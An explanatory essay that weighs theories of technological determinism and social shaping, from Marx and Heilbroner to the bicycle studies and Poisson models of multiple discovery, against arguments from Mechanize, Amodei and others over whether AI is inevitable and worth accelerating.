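# Is technological progress inevitable, and should it be sped up? Determinism, human choice and the expected-value case for accelerating AI

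## The two questions and the terms they use

Technological determinism is the claim that technology develops by a logic of its own, that it shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. The opposing view, social shaping, is that interests, institutions and choices determine which technologies people build and in what form. A second debate is about acceleration, which means deliberately developing a technology sooner, and whether having it sooner is worth the added danger. The two debates are separate, because people who agree on whether a technology is inevitable can still disagree about whether to speed it up. Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often involve both.

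In October 2025, the three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a short essay titled *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilization, at least to a first approximation. Whatever anyone chooses now, they say, people will end up with much the same inventions, in "roughly the same order" and by much the same route. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor. Their evidence is mostly historical: inventions that several people made independently, and societies that developed the same tools without contact. Yet they also call full automation so desirable that people should accelerate it, and they close by advertising jobs for software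 engineers who want to help.

### Five claims in one passage

The essay combines five claims, and each needs its own support:

1. Physics and incentives settle which technologies humanity eventually develops.
2. Physics and incentives settle when each technology appears.
3. Physics and incentives settle what form each technology takes and who controls it.
4. The arrival of the technology at issue, in this case full automation, will be good.
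5. People should bring that arrival forward.

A fixed list of future inventions would not determine when each one arrives. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks people who think radically longer lives and engineered happiness will never happen whether they doubt the feasibility or only the timescale, and whether they would still say never if given ten thousand years rather than fifty. Someone could be certain that medicine will halt ageing within ten thousand years and still not know whether anyone now alive will benefit. Long gaps do occur. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, cites a Greek astronomical calculating machine of the second century BC. According to Drago, nobody built anything comparably complex again until the fourteenth century AD at the earliest.

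Barnett and colleagues rely on the idea of a tech tree, in which each invention depends on earlier ones. They point out that nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or an electric light before learning to generate electricity. These dependencies fix the order of inventions only in part. Lenses and generators sit on different branches, so neither dependency settles which of them comes first, and inventions on separate branches can change places if people put more money and talent into one of them. Drago thinks this makes room for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones to change their order. He argues that, in principle, defences against cyberattack need not come after the means of attack. It is harder to say how far the order could be changed in practice, because protective and dangerous technologies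 may share most of their prerequisites.

Barnett and colleagues make a separate argument about the form technology takes, namely whether machines replace people or assist them. A vacuum cleaner helps a worker who still has to be in the room, whereas a humanoid robot needs no worker, so a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. They infer that in virtually every job, machines that replace people will in the long run outcompete machines that assist them. If this inference is sound, it settles that one feature of the technology but leaves open who owns the robots, what rules govern their use and how carefully their makers test them. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, for example, accepts that automation is inevitable but locates the threat to human agency in the social and economic inequality that shapes how people apply it.

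Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also separates a technology's arrival from its form. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with some fixed probability of disaster. He argues that whether someone can use a system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can inspect it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei has a commercial interest in concluding that careful companies should keep building, but it is still true that two versions of the same invention can differ greatly in the harm they do.

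If the dates were fixed, trying to hasten automation would be pointless, since it would arrive on the same day whether a company hired a thousand engineers to speed it up or none. Drago uses this point to criticize Mechanize's recruiting. He says that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it, and he compares the founders to Marx, who called the proletarian revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet calling for it.

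The objection defeats a strict timetable, but it does less damage to the founders' own position. They allow that bans and regulation can delay a technology, and they describe the only real choice as whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to begin it. They can consistently hold that the outcome is inevitable and that its timing can change. But if engineers can move the date forward, then regulators, or engineers who stay away, may be able to move it back. Inevitability gives no guidance about which to attempt, so the case for hurrying has to rest entirely on the claim that earlier is better.

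That does not follow from the technology being good. If a company sells a vaccine before finishing its trials, it may injure people whom a corrected version would have protected two years later. So the case for acceleration has to weigh what people would gain by having the technology earlier against what waiting would make safer. In this essay, Barnett and colleagues describe the gains, including vast abundance and medical cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people now living, but say almost nothing about the safety that waiting might bring. *Water Above the Ocean*, which leans towards technological determinism, complains that the founders argue at length that technology determines how societies turn out, then spend a paragraph and a half, without evidence, on why the result will be good. The complaint is fair to this essay, but not to everything the founders have written.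 *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published the following month, addresses the charge that their work will destroy the world.

### Why the dispute is pressing in late 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to argue in public about how fast to go. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain" and that developers had to slow down, although stopping was neither feasible nor desirable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from his essay in which he says Anthropic had already put off pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had paused training of its most capable models in September. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*,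 the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should be allowed to outstrip humans.

Neither proposal satisfied everyone. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international deal. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, took the other side, telling a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the South China Morning Post).

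All of these people think human decisions can change the date. Amodei comes closest to Mechanize on whether the technology will arrive, since he thinks stopping it is infeasible, but he disagrees with them about speed. A six-week delay is weak evidence against any claim about the long run. Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is compatible with a determinist's claims about centuries, or even decades.

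### Terms for weighing gains against risks

Arguments about whether to hurry use a small vocabulary from decision theory and moral philosophy. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Imagine a treatment that has a 90 per cent chance of adding ten years to a patient's life and a 10 per cent chance of taking forty away. Its expected value is

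0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 years.

If the chance of the bad outcome rises to 20 per cent, the expected value falls to zero. In much of the dispute over AI, people agree on how to calculate expected value but disagree about the probabilities or the size of the gains and losses. Some also doubt that expected value should decide the matter. A patient who dreads losing forty years might refuse the treatment even at the better odds, and that would not obviously be a mistake.

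A hazard rate is the chance of dying, or of a catastrophe, per year. If it stays constant at *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and the average wait before the event is about 1/*h* years. Bostrom gives the example of a person who kept the mortality of a 20-year-old for ever and so had a life expectancy of about a thousand years, which corresponds to a hazard rate of roughly 0.1 per cent a year. Half of such people would still die before about the age of 700. Ordinary lives are much shorter because the hazard rate rises steeply with age, so anyone who expects AI to halt ageing sees a large loss in every year of delay.

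The same arithmetic lets us compare estimates of catastrophic risk. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of not surviving the next five centuries, and that the astronomer Martin Rees, writing in 2003, gave it no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Spread evenly over the years, Leslie's figure comes to about 0.07 per cent a year and Rees's to at least 0.7 per cent, ten times as much. Bostrom warns that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them, so neither estimate is very reliable.

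Some risks come from a single event rather than at a rate per year. If the danger lies in switching on a particular machine, waiting does not add to it, and may reduce it if engineers use the time well. But deaths from age and disease accumulate with every year of waiting. In early 2026, Bostrom published a model of timing for weighing these two kinds of loss against each other.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed half the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be one even if it killed nobody. Bostrom's 2009 wording is slightly different because it refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". That might not include a future in which machines flourished after humans died out.

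How bad extinction would be depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, count. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too. If a couple decides against having a child who would have been happy, there is no loss to the child on the person-affecting view, because the child never exists. On an impersonal view, the happiness the child would have had is a reason, perhaps a weak one, to have the child. The difference is much larger for extinction. On the person-affecting view, the loss consists of the years that people now living would lose and whatever else they would suffer. On an impersonal view, it also includes the welfare of every later generation, so a modest chance of extinction can outweigh almost any benefit to the living.

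### Determinism about technology and determinism about everything

Philosophers also use the word "determinism" for a much broader thesis, which people sometimes bring into arguments about technology by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes this thesis as the idea that every event "is necessitated by antecedent events and conditions together with the ...". Those events include human decisions. Suppose a parliament votes to ban human cloning, and a clinic that would otherwise have opened stays shut. If causal determinism is true, earlier events necessitated the vote, but the vote is still the reason the clinic stayed shut.

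Mechanize's founders say that humanity will develop the same technologies regardless of what people choose, which implies that different choices would have led to roughly the same outcome. Causal determinism doesn't support this claim, since in a world of strict causes a different choice would normally have different effects. Drago's theological label fits better than it may first appear, because predestination as he describes it also settles a person's fate before that person has done anything.

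A technology could also be inevitable even if causal determinism is false. Radioactive decay might be a matter of pure chance, for example, and ten rival states could still all build the same weapon because each feared the other nine. The Stanford entry records no agreement on whether causal determinism is true, or on what it would mean for human agency if it were. The dispute about technology can proceed without an answer, because it depends on evidence about what happened when inventors, firms and governments chose differently.

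## What technological determinists and their critics claim

The modern argument over technological determinism goes back to one sentence by Karl Marx. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) he wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", and that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Read literally, this means that the technology a society uses to grind corn determines its class system. Scholars still disagree about whether Marx meant it literally.

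In *Marx and the Machine*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1984) argues that a full determinist has to believe both that machines make history and that technical change has no social causes. Many people believe only the first. For instance, someone may think that the car remade American cities, but also that Americans came to own so many cars because their governments built roads and neglected trams.

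The philosopher William Shaw defends the determinist reading of Marx in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord* (1979). He relies most on an 1859 preface in which Marx says that people enter into "relations of production" (who works with whom, and who owns what) suited to the stage that their "productive forces" have reached. When the forces outgrow the relations, a period of revolution begins. Shaw also explains a mechanism that Marx only hinted at. People do not willingly give up gains in productive power, so they change the relations of production when these stop them from using those gains. The old ruling class resists, but the class that can use the new forces wins in the long run.

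Whether Marx was a technological determinist depends largely on what counts as a productive force. Shaw accepts that Marx included workers' skills, knowledge and experience, and that these seem to be the most important forces. He concludes that "technological determinism" is a slight misnomer. MacKenzie thinks this concession undermines far more than the label, since if conscious skill is one of the forces that drive history, people shape history at least as much as machines do. He adds that Marx, in his long discussion of machinery in *Capital*, argued that capitalist social relations had shaped large-scale mechanized production. Marx claimed there that one could write a whole history of the inventions since 1830 that served only to arm employers against workers' revolts.

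MacKenzie also follows the critic Raymond Williams in distinguishing two senses of "determine", to compel and to set limits (as in the determination of a lease). In the second sense, technology sets limits within which people act, and people can push against those limits.

Shaw has the better case on Marx's general statements, and MacKenzie on the one place where Marx looked closely at actual machines. Marx's remark linking the hand-mill to feudal lords holds up poorly as history on either reading. MacKenzie cites the historian Marc Bloch, whose work suggests that the lords tried to suppress hand-mills because a central water-mill made it easier to extract dues from peasants.

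### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) split Marx's remark into two questions: why technologies appear in the order they do, and how a given technology affects the society that uses it. On the first question, he believed that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so nobody could reach hydroelectric power without mastering steam, or nuclear power without going through the age of electricity.

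He had three pieces of evidence. The first was simultaneous invention, the kind of independent discovery that Mechanize's founders also cite. The second was that technology doesn't leap ahead. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. The third was that many scientists, he thought, would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead, which would make little sense if inventions arrived at random. He granted that none of this was proof.

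Heilbroner then gave two reasons why the order should be fixed. The first is that people can rarely build what nobody yet understands. The second is that even a machine people understand requires industries capable of making it. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but a spinning toy is much easier to make than a machine that delivers cheap power. James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder because their suppliers could barely cast large iron cylinders accurately. Other industries must also be able to adapt their products to the new machine. That takes specialized firms and a large stock of capital, which societies accumulate slowly.

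Like the dependencies in Mechanize's tech tree, these constraints only partly fix the order of development, which is far from showing that technology follows a single avenue. A water-wheel can turn an electric generator without a steam engine. The workshops that made the first generators had learned part of their trade from steam engines, but one run of history makes it hard to tell whether that was necessary. Heilbroner saw the danger of mistaking "after" for "because of". He tentatively suggested that scientific understanding had developed in roughly the same sequence in Greece, China, the Arab world and the modern West. This supports his view less than it seems to, because Arab scholars had read the Greeks and Europeans had read both, so the cases were not all independent.

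Heilbroner was more cautious on the second question. The hand-mill suited craftsmen who worked at home and kept their own hours, whereas the steam-mill needed operatives working at one site, on the machine's timetable and under managers. So technology largely determines what kinds of worker and supervisor a society needs, but not who owns the factory. The Soviet Union had much the same machines as capitalist countries, and Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*. Heilbroner also passed on a warning from the scholar S. C. Gilfillan about engineers who credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, when Japan had women office workers and hardly used typewriters.

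Heilbroner called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James, and he narrowed it further by the end of the essay. Some societies invent a lot and others very little, for reasons he admitted nobody understood. Rewards also influence the direction of invention. Manufacturers tried interchangeable parts in France and then in England, but the system became established only in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. He concluded that technological determinism is a problem of one historical period, "high capitalism and low socialism", in which people have unleashed technical change before building the means to guide it.

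This is a large concession, because if technology seems to run by itself only where institutions are too weak to direct it, stronger institutions could change that. Heilbroner expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology. He was right to expect continued rapid technical change, but his forecasts were less accurate about society. Little more than a decade before Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan took office, he wrote that society's surrender to market forces was on the wane.

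### Ellul and Winner on technology out of control

In *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964), the French sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul wrote about "technique", by which he meant any method that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, whether in industry, administration, propaganda or sport. He argued that once people agree to judge methods by efficiency, they have nothing left to decide. If one surgical method measurably outperforms another, the surgeon who adopts it is only registering a result. Techniques also create problems that call for more technique, as cars created the need for traffic lights and then for traffic engineers, so technique as a whole keeps growing although nobody has chosen it.

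The weak point in Ellul's argument is its reliance on people agreeing to judge methods by efficiency, because they could stop doing so. Efficiency also depends on the goal, since the fastest surgery may leave the worst scar. Ellul partly allowed for people changing course. In his foreword to the American edition, he said that his forecast would fail if enough people became aware of the threat and resolved to change the course of events.

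Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, gave the idea a more political form in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that large technical systems work only under certain conditions, and that people have to rearrange their surroundings to supply them. A country that depends on cars, for example, needs refineries, motorways, insurers and parking laws. Eventually people fit their aims to what the system can deliver, which Winner called reverse adaptation. An electricity company that has built too many power stations may campaign for people to use more electricity. People can thus lose control of technology through many steps, each reasonable to whoever takes it, without machines having wills of their own.

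By this stage one label covered some very different claims, and the political scientist Bruce Bimber tried to sort them out. He distinguished three senses of technological determinism:

- In the *normative* sense, a society is technologically determined when its members let efficiency and productivity crowd out moral and political judgement. Ellul's theory fits here.
- In the *nomological* sense, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology leave only one path open, and society must follow it whatever its members want. Heilbroner's grand avenue comes close.
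- In the sense of *unintended consequences*, technologies have effects that nobody foresaw or chose, as when the makers of refrigerators damaged the ozone layer.

Bimber argued that only the nomological sense deserves the name. The normative version is about culture, since people hold the norms and could drop them. Unforeseen effects show ignorance rather than necessity, and tax laws also have such effects. He concluded that Marx was not a technological determinist by this standard. Almost nobody else is either. Even the founders of Mechanize say that the future is fixed only to a first approximation, so most of what people believe could still be true if the strict version were refuted.

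### The bicycle and the case for social shaping

Smith (1994) reports in *Does Technology Drive History?* that historians who look closely at where technologies come from generally find them to be social products, open to democratic control. The best-known method for studying these origins comes from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker.

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, begin with a rule from the sociology of science that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Some physicists once believed in N-rays, which do not exist. Under this rule, a sociologist cannot explain physicists' belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays exist, because the same kind of explanation would not work for N-rays. Pinch and Bijker extend the rule to machines. They argue that historians cannot say a design won because it worked better,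 since whether it worked, and for whom, is part of what historians have to explain.

Their main example is the bicycle. The standard bicycle of the 1870s was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Riders sat high up and had a fair chance of pitching over the handlebars.

An investigator first identifies the *relevant social groups*, each made up of people who attach the same meaning to the machine. For the bicycle, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* names producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling.

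The investigator then describes the bicycle as each group saw it. To young men showing off in the park, the Ordinary was a "Macho machine" whose danger was part of the appeal, while to others it was an "Unsafe machine". Pinch and Bijker call this *interpretive flexibility*. Each group saw different problems and so pushed the design in a different direction, racers towards bigger wheels and cautious riders towards smaller ones. A single problem could also have different solutions. A long skirt made an Ordinary nearly impossible to ride, so either makers could change the bicycle or women could change their clothes.

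A design settles at *closure*, when the groups no longer see a problem. One way to reach closure is to announce that the problem is solved, as the makers of the Facile, a somewhat lower machine, did when they advertised it as almost completely safe. Another is to redefine the problem, and *The Social Construction*, a set of teaching notes, describes how this happened with the air-filled tyre. John Boyd Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it. It was ugly and awkward to engineer, and racing cyclists did not care about vibration. Then it turned out to be faster, which mattered a great deal to racers. By 1898 people took "bicycle" to mean the low-wheeled safety bicycle, with its diamond frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker date the start of the change to 1879, so it took 19 years (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2022). Klein and Kleinman (2002) explain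 in *The Social Construction of Technology* that, on Pinch and Bijker's account, design stops because the relevant groups accept that a machine "works for them", not because it works in some objective sense.

The story is a persuasive argument against the view that the safety bicycle was just the next step after the Ordinary. However, it relies on physics more than the method allows. Racing cyclists decided that speed mattered, but physics determined which tyre was faster. Chains and gears let a bicycle with a small driving wheel go as fast as one with a large wheel, whatever any social group thought. A determinist could add that, after 19 years of argument, the design was roughly the one a good engineer would have recommended at the start.

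Closure need not be permanent either. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, extends the bicycle example to a later design controversy. He argues that Pinch and Bijker separate a machine's development too sharply from the wider society around it and say too little about the social groups their explanation depends on.

Winner (1993) had a different complaint. *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* argues that such work shows "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". Its practitioners explain why one bicycle design prevailed, for example, but not what the bicycle then did for the independence of young women. Winner also asked about people who have no voice in the process but have to live with its results. The method can easily miss them because investigators find the relevant groups by looking for people who mention the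 machine. If engineers plan a dam without consulting the families whose valley it will flood, those families may not appear in the records.

Pinch and Bijker can fairly reply that they included people who hated bicycles and people whom the Ordinary excluded, but those groups complained loudly enough to leave evidence. They have no such reply to Winner's first point, which limits what the bicycle can show about determinism. Of MacKenzie's two claims, Pinch and Bijker challenge the one about where machines come from but barely test the one that machines make history.

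### Hughes on young and old systems

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought that determinists and their critics were describing the same systems at different ages. A young system is open to influence. Before the First World War, London had dozens of small electricity companies using many different voltages and frequencies, while one large company came to supply most of Chicago. The laws of electricity were the same in both cities, and London's supply was fragmented largely because its local authorities guarded their independence.

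As a system grows, it acquires expensive factories, trained staff, suppliers, regulations and customers, which make it harder to redirect. Hughes called this *technological momentum*. One of his cases was the German chemical firm BASF, whose engineers had learned before 1914 to make ammonia from gases at very high pressure. When wartime demand collapsed, the company still had the factories and staff, so it looked for other uses for high-pressure processes and began making methanol, then petrol from coal. By 1933 its successor, IG Farben, had invested so much in synthetic petrol that it accepted a guaranteed price from the new Nazi government.

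Momentum describes technological change better than either simple theory because it allows the balance between choice and constraint to shift over time. It also means that people have the most influence over a system when they know least about what it will do. But momentum is hard to measure in advance. Hughes accepted that a large enough shock could change the course of even a mature system, so when a system does change, a historian can always say afterwards that it had less momentum than it seemed to have.

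### Dafoe's reconciliation, tested on the mill

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a more general way to reconcile the two sides. He observed that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a criticism, to dismiss claims without examining them. He instead treats it as a family of claims, some stronger than others, about how autonomous technology is and how much power it has over society. It also matters what "technology" refers to, because a claim that is absurd about a single device may be reasonable about a whole system of machines, firms and users.

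Dafoe then asks when each kind of claim holds, and he stresses scale most. Determinism looks more accurate over centuries and across whole civilizations, which he attributes to military and economic competition, while choice looks more accurate over a few years or inside one firm or town. *Dilemmas of Determinism* also traces part of the disagreement among scholars to the scales they study. On this view, the historians of the bicycle and the theorists of civilization can both be right.

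Marx's example of mills is a convenient test of Heilbroner's claim that technology advances along a set path. Over two thousand years, European milling does seem to fit it. Water-mills replaced hand-mills, and the Domesday survey of 1086 recorded well over five thousand mills in England. Steam followed in the nineteenth century. Each change reduced the human labour needed to produce a sack of flour, and no ruler stopped the process for long.

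In the 1330s the abbot of St Albans, who owned the local mills and wanted the milling fees, confiscated the townspeople's hand-mills and paved his parlour with the stones. In 1381, during the Peasants' Revolt, the townspeople broke in and tore up the floor. Whether a family there ground its own corn in 1350 depended on whether the abbot could enforce his monopoly, and had little to do with which mill was more efficient.

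So the thesis holds up here, but partly because people describe events in less detail at larger scales. "Europeans came to grind corn with less labour" is vaguer than "the abbot owned the mill and charged what he liked", and it leaves out what the people of St Albans were fighting about. History often looks more determined at larger scales because broad descriptions omit the details that could have gone differently.

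Delays also look shorter on a larger scale. The Romans had water-mills by the first century BC, but Bloch thought they remained uncommon for centuries, partly because slaves made grinding cheap. Archaeologists have since found more Roman mills than he knew of, so the delay was probably shorter than he believed. But even a delay of 500 years, which hardly shows in a survey of civilizations, means about twenty generations of people grinding by hand. Decisions about AI in the next ten years are at the scale of St Albans, where Dafoe's thesis leaves the most room for choice.

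### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied the argument to AI in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They reject technological determinism, and especially "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens quotes this passage to criticize the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also expect it to spread through society slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did, with institutions doing much to shape the result.

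The reasoning depends on what happens after an invention, when somebody has to decide to change something at every stage. In his slides on the *AI as Normal Technology* project, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products that companies build with it, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters come next and might make simple apps for themselves, and people adapt more deeply only later. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. Electric motors are the standard precedent. Factory owners who just swapped a steam engine for a motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, once they had rebuilt their factories so that each machine could have its own motor.

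This is a strong argument against predicting society's future from a model's abilities. It is much weaker against the claim that the models themselves are inevitable, because most of the choices it describes come after the invention. A reader could accept all of it and still agree with Mechanize that someone will develop the technology for full automation. Predicting slow adoption from past cases is also in some tension with rejecting determinism. If institutions have absorbed every major technology at about the same pace, that is the kind of large-scale regularity determinists look for, although it comes from human habit rather than the technology.

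*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes the comparison with earlier technologies. It argues that a change can arrive gradually and still be "categorically different" from everything before it. The slow electrification of factories is reassuring about AI only if people keep making the decisions at each stage, as factory owners did. If AI systems took over much of the designing, buying and reorganizing, the human delays that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would shrink. They do not expect this, and they argue that people can stay in control without drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs.

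## Simultaneous invention as evidence of inevitability

If two people independently invent the same thing within a few months, the invention did not depend on either of them in particular. Determinists generalize from such cases. They argue that if most inventions had a second inventor close behind the first, removing any one person would change little, so the sequence of inventions must depend on something larger than individual choices.

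In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They thought the list could be considerably longer, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, called such cases *multiples*, and discoveries with only one discoverer *singletons*. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are studying the problem. He added that this hypothesis was itself a multiple, because people had kept rediscovering it for centuries.

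Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's stronger claim that discoveries made independently by more than one person are the dominant pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person need explaining. Their cleanest example is aluminium. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both worked out how to extract it by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in England that April. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that Gray meant to patent a similar invention he was still working on.

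These cases are strong evidence against the idea that progress depends on a few irreplaceable geniuses, but much weaker evidence against social shaping. Bell and Gray both arrived at the telephone while trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. In a country with no telegraph industry, perhaps neither would have been working on the problem. Merton similarly says that scientists far apart can make the same discovery because similar social and intellectual forces act on them. His second condition, attention, also depends on what a society funds and rewards. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley concludes from surveys of hundreds of important technologies that invention is largely "a social, not an individual, phenomenon". Inventors may be replaceable while the society that supports them is not, since a government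 that shut down a whole field would stop both Bell and Gray.

According to John Hedley Brooke in the *London Review of Books*, Merton regarded singletons as multiples that the first discoverer had forestalled, and cited scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence that rivals were close behind. That is plausible for many discoveries, but it makes the claim hard to test, because even a discovery made by one person counts as support. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a statement of Merton's view that calls it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis".

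### What chance alone would produce

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's multiples with what chance would produce. He imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded men who each reach up and grab one. Some apples end up in two or three hands and others in none. If μ is the average number of hands per apple, the Poisson distribution gives the share of apples that exactly *k* men grab:

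P(*k*) = e^(−μ) × μ^*k* / *k*!

With μ = 1, the share that nobody grabs is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. Another 37 per cent are each grabbed by one man, and the remaining 26 per cent by two or more. The table compares these proportions with the 264 multiples in Merton's collection.

| Independent discoverers | Expected per 1,000 possible findings | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
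| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | fewer than 1 | 11 |

Frequent multiples are compatible with a great many missed inventions. In Price's orchard, more than one man had grabbed 264 of the 632 picked apples, or 42 per cent, yet another 368 apples stayed on the tree. Someone who studied only the picked apples might conclude that somebody was bound to pick every apple.

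The psychologist Dean Simonton adopted the Poisson model in the 1970s and argued that chance could explain much of the pattern that others had credited to the spirit of the age. He spent a decade building a larger collection of multiples, which eventually reached 1,434.

The fit is good for pairs, triplets and quadruplets but gets worse further down the table. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triplets divided by the number of pairs equals μ/3, quadruplets divided by triplets equals μ/4, and so on, so each ratio gives an estimate of μ. Merton's figures give estimates of about 0.9, 1.3 and 1.8. The last depends on only six quintuplets, but the eleven cases with six or more discoverers are far more than the model predicts. *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (Simonton, 1986) defended the Poisson approach against a rival model by the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard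 Wanner.

More recent work also counts against the simple model. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined 12,564 highly cited papers that had largely displaced the earlier work they cited most, and treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiples. It found far more large clusters of multiples than a Poisson distribution predicts, and the same long tail in Merton's and Simonton's collections and in a database of protein structures.

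The most likely explanation is that some possible findings attract many more searchers than others. If half of them have 1.8 discoverers on average and the other half have 0.2, the overall average is still 1 and the share found more than once barely changes, at 28 per cent. But the share that nobody finds rises from 37 to 49 per cent, and most of those are in the neglected half.

Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. This does not follow from the shape of the distribution, because their data include only discoveries that someone made. Their count of multiples is also questionable. One of their two main examples pairs the 1953 paper on DNA by James Watson and Francis Crick with the one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data. The other, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing on the limits of formal logic, is much better.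 *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that the index may also miss a simultaneous breakthrough if one of the two papers cites the other.

Two facts favour the determinist. First, people stop looking for a discovery once it is public, so the record understates how many would have made it. Second, the 37 per cent applies to a fixed period. If people searched at the same rate for three times as long, μ would rise to 3 and the share missed would fall to 5 per cent. In the uneven example, however, they would still miss 55 per cent of the neglected half.

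### How often rediscovery happens

A list of multiples can't give a rate of simultaneous discovery, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count both kinds of discovery. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences, and 63 per cent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2 per cent said it had happened on their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

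Structural biology allows a more direct count. Researchers who work out a protein's shape normally deposit it in the Protein Data Bank before publication, where it usually stays confidential until the paper comes out, so the records show when two teams were unknowingly working on the same protein. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that this happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Another study tracked 3,488 new technical terms in evolutionary medicine and found that 5.6 per cent of them first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks that figure is too high, since some of those papers may have shared an author.

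Patents give a far lower rate. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, so when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office had to decide who had come first. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares them with 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of 0.02 per cent. The gap may partly reflect how science and patent law assign credit. The management scholar Michaël Bikard notes in INSEAD Knowledge that science can share credit among several teams in a way that patent law does not.

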